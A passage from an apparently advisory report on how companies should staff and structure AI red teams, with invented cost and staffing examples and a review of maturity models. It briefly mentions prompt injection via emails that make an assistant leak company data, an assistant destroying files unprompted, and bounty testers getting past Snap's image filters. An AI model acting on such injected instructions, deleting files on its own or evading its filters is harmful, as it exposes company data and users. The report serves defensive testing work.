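A sensible compromise is for the tool to score every reply and a person to check a sample. The sample should include plenty of replies that the tool marked safe, since a fault missed there would reach customers. The company will probably have to organise this check itself. Of the 23 red-teaming tools CSET surveyed, 18 could run tests directly against a system. More than half of those 18 used AI to score the replies, and none had a built-in way for people to score them. The tools' documentation did not discuss how reliable the scores were.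 Choosing the human judges also takes thought, because the practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) mostly trusted human judgement more than automated scoring but had no common standard for selecting judges.

Someone also has to decide which threats to test. CSET gives the example of a testing tool that hides instructions in emails to make an assistant leak company data. Its results would reveal little about whether the assistant might destroy files on its own while helping an honest employee. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier studies, which found that automated tools test more broadly but miss some real-world harms because they lack context.

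Automation is likely to save more time on low-risk systems, where most tests are repeats, than on high-risk ones, where each release may need new attacks.

### Three invented organisations

The table applies the calculation to a start-up, a regional bank and a large online platform. All the figures are invented, and each tester again has 30 usable weeks a year.

| | 40-person start-up | Regional bank | Online platform |
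|---|---|---|---|
| What needs testing | One chatbot with 6 major releases a year | 30 AI systems with 2 major releases each | 300 major releases a year across many products |
| Independent testing | 1 release × 2 weeks = 2 weeks | 8 systems × 2 releases × 4 weeks = 64 weeks | 30 releases × 4 weeks = 120 weeks |
| Other testing | 5 releases × 2 weeks = 10 weeks | 22 systems × 2 releases × 1 week = 44 weeks | 270 releases × half a week = 135 weeks |
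| Total staff time | 0.4 of a person | 3.6 people | 8.5 people |
| Recommended structure | Existing team, with one outside test a year | Hybrid with a central team of three | Hybrid with a larger central team and a few embedded specialists |

The start-up sells bicycle parts, and its chatbot helps customers choose them. A full-time red teamer would be idle for more than half the year. The company should ask a quality engineer who didn't build the chatbot to spend a little over one protected day a week testing it, and pay an outside firm to test the biggest release. It also needs the minimum safeguards for a small team, including sending the reports to someone other than the product head.

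The recommendation would change if the start-up sold medicines, because its leaders would then have good reason to want an independent test before every major release, however small the company. At Forrester's prices, which start at $25,000 for basic automated testing, six outside tests a year would cost at least $150,000. Making two major releases a year instead of six would cut that by two-thirds. The company could also stop the chatbot from answering questions about doses, which would remove much of the danger at almost no cost.

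The bank has more to test and less tolerance for mistakes. Eight of its systems can affect customers' money or loan applications. Testing them takes 64 weeks of work a year, too much for security staff who also handle live incidents. Three central testers could do this work and have 26 weeks left to check product teams' results and cover for absences. They should report to the head of security or risk. The staff who run the other 22 systems, such as a meeting summariser, can test them with attacks from the central team.

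A fully dedicated team is a realistic alternative for the bank. Four people could test all 30 systems, only one more than the hybrid's central team needs, although they would take longer than the product teams to learn each minor system. Leaders with a very low risk appetite might reasonably pay for the fourth person. If only two of the 30 systems were high-risk, independent testing would take 16 weeks, and the bank's existing security team could probably do it with some outside help.

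The platform can't have independent experts test every release. Even at two weeks per release, 300 releases would need 20 people, and the risky ones take longer. Under the recommended structure, a central team tests a tenth of releases, more than Microsoft's rough ratio of four operations per 100 reviews would suggest. Product teams test the rest, mostly with automated tools. The central team needs four people for its own tests and perhaps two more to maintain the tools and check samples of the product teams' work.

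Two or three of the platform's products may change too often for testers outside the product team to keep up. Each of these should have an embedded specialist who reports to the central team's manager. The main reason to change this structure would be evidence that product teams are missing serious faults. Even then, the platform should first find out whether better tests or training would fix the problem, because moving another 30 releases a year to the central team would take about four more testers.

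### What maturity models can contribute

Several organisations publish maturity models, which describe stages that a company can compare itself with. These models are useful for finding gaps but give little help in choosing a red-team structure.

Companies sometimes look first to OWASP's two guides to AI red teaming. The Gen AI Red Teaming Guide (OWASP, January 2025) has a chapter on mature red teaming that lists components rather than levels, including links with the legal and risk departments, a mix of skills, rules of engagement and a clear route for urgent findings. The newer GenAI Red Teaming Manual explains how to carry out an operation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes eight phases from planning to repairs and mentions no maturity levels. OWASP's separate AI Maturity Assessment has three levels, which Tripwire describes as running from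 ad hoc awareness to continuous improvement.

Two maturity models from 2026 cover AI security as a whole. SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* is a questionnaire that includes a question on red teaming, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* covers 12 areas of a security programme. Two other models are for conventional cyber red teams. Practitioners Potti, Potti and Edgeworth wrote *A model for building and improving your internal Red Team*, and FS-ISAC's *Know Thyself* describes a more detailed model from the red team at Humana, a US health insurer.

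| Model | Levels | What it implies about structure |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP guide | None | Red teamers need partners across the organisation |
| SANS Institute | 5 | Ordinary penetration tests that include AI are level 2; a dedicated AI red-team programme is level 4 |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 5 | Small organisations may aim for levels 2 to 3; most should not aim for level 5 |
| Potti and colleagues | 3 | Outsiders carry out all operations at level 1 and some at level 2; level 3 has specialised staff who can still bring in outsiders |
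| Humana, via FS-ISAC | 5, for each of 27 subjects | The company already has dedicated red teamers, perhaps only two or three |

All of these levels rest on their creators' judgement. The Cloud Security Alliance calls its own "qualitative, not quantitative". In *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, Mogull (2026) says that the model's overall structure drew more than 600 public comments, but that the public had not yet reviewed the indicators separating one level from the next when the model came out in May. The publishers' accounts include no data showing that organisations at higher levels release safer AI. As with the security-champion surveys, a high score mainly shows that a company follows many of the recommended practices.

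The SANS scale could also push a company towards the wrong structure. It puts a dedicated programme two levels above ordinary penetration testing, so the bicycle-parts start-up would score poorly for making a sensible choice. But SANS Institute (2026) says that no single level is right for everyone, and that a 30-person company with evidence for stage 2 is more secure than a large one that claims stage 3 without evidence.

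Requiring evidence is the most useful idea in these models. Under the SANS rules, a company that can't point to a document, policy or metric should give itself no more than 2 out of 5. For red teaming, good evidence would be the last report, a saved attack and a record of the retest. A manager will learn more from asking for these than from a long discussion of whether the company is at level 3 or 4.

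### What to build first and when to buy

A company that starts by hiring a red team may find that nobody is ready to use its findings. The following order avoids most of that waste:

1. List the AI systems and give each one an owner. OWASP recommends rating their risk by how independently they act, how sensitive their data is and how much harm they could do.
2. Get ordinary security into reasonable shape. OWASP warns that AI red teaming has limited value without secure software development. For conventional red teams, the Advanced Cyber Security Center's *Beyond Compliance* (2020) recommends first having an established blue team and a tested plan for handling incidents.
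3. Decide who receives the findings and who can stop a launch.
4. Test the riskiest system. If nobody in the company knows how, hire outsiders and have an employee work alongside them.
5. Save the successful attacks and replay them automatically at each major release.
6. Use the time these tests took to redo the staffing calculation, then decide whether to hire or reorganise.

A company with one chatbot can finish the first three steps quickly. A larger company shouldn't wait for a perfect list before it tests a system it already knows is dangerous.

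A company that needs only a few tests a year will usually spend less by buying them from an outside firm than by hiring a tester. As an invented example, suppose a tester costs $180,000 a year, including overheads, and an outside firm charges $45,000 per test. The costs are equal at four tests a year, and hiring is cheaper above that. A tester with 30 usable weeks could do up to 15 two-week tests a year, which would bring the cost down to $12,000 each. A company can replace these figures with its own salaries and quotes.

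A company should sometimes buy an outside test even if it has its own testers. Ofcom thinks outsiders are particularly useful for specialised or high-risk harms, such as those involving terrorism or biological weapons, where few companies employ an expert. An outside test also makes sense when everyone inside the company depends on the product head. For some tests at European banks, the law requires outside testers.

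A company can also pay outside testers for results instead of a fixed fee. Snap, the social media company, worked with HackerOne to reward people who could make its AI features produce prohibited images, starting with about 100 descriptions of images to aim for. Ofcom quotes a member of Snap's AI safety team, who said that many of the testers knew little about AI but got past the filters through creativity and persistence. Rewards like these suit a company that knows which outputs it wants to prevent, but are less suitable for an internal tool full of customer records, which the company can't show to strangers.

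External testers are a poor choice for weekly work, because hiring them for every small update would soon cost more than an employee's salary.

### Signs that a structure no longer fits

A company that grows from three AI systems to 30 may need a different red-team structure. The clearest sign is usually a queue of releases waiting to be tested. For example, three testers who each complete 15 two-week tests a year can do 45 in total. If the company needs 48, three releases will launch untested or late, and the shortfall will grow with each new system.

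| Current structure | Sign of trouble | Change to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Existing team | Live incidents cancel the planned AI tests two quarters in a row, or the yearly need passes 30 weeks | Hire a full-time AI tester, then form a small central team |
| Embedded | Teams give the same fault different ratings, or outsiders find serious faults that the insiders' reports left out | Give the testers a common manager outside the product groups and shared tools |
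| Dedicated | Products wait longer for a test than the time between their releases | Let product teams test low-risk systems |
| Hybrid | Spot checks keep finding high-risk systems in the low-risk tier, or serious faults appear where two products connect | Re-rate the systems, test connected products together and enlarge the central team if needed |

These thresholds are rules of thumb. One bad quarter may only mean that someone was ill, and reorganising a team interrupts its testing, so it makes sense to check whether the problem lasts before changing the structure. Some queues can also be shortened without reorganising. If testers spend half their time retyping old attacks, automating that work would help more than adding another manager.

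A structure can also be too large. If the bank retired six of its eight high-risk systems, its three central testers would have only 16 weeks of independent testing to share between them. Their managers might be tempted to invent operations to keep them busy. It would be better to move one or two of them into general security work and call on their AI skills when needed.

It is hard to notice when an experienced red team has stopped finding anything new, because its reports still arrive on time and its scores improve. The company may conclude that its products are safe. *Illusion of Control*, an article on the security blog Embrace The Red, argues that even an organisation at the top of a maturity model may only be confirming its own views. It recommends setting up an entirely new red team that starts without insider knowledge or the old team's assumptions.

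Few companies can afford a second permanent team, but most could try a smaller, temporary version. The bank could give two capable employees from other departments two weeks to attack its riskiest system before they see any earlier reports. If they find a serious fault using a method the central team has never tried, the bank should bring new people into that team before paying for more of the same tests.
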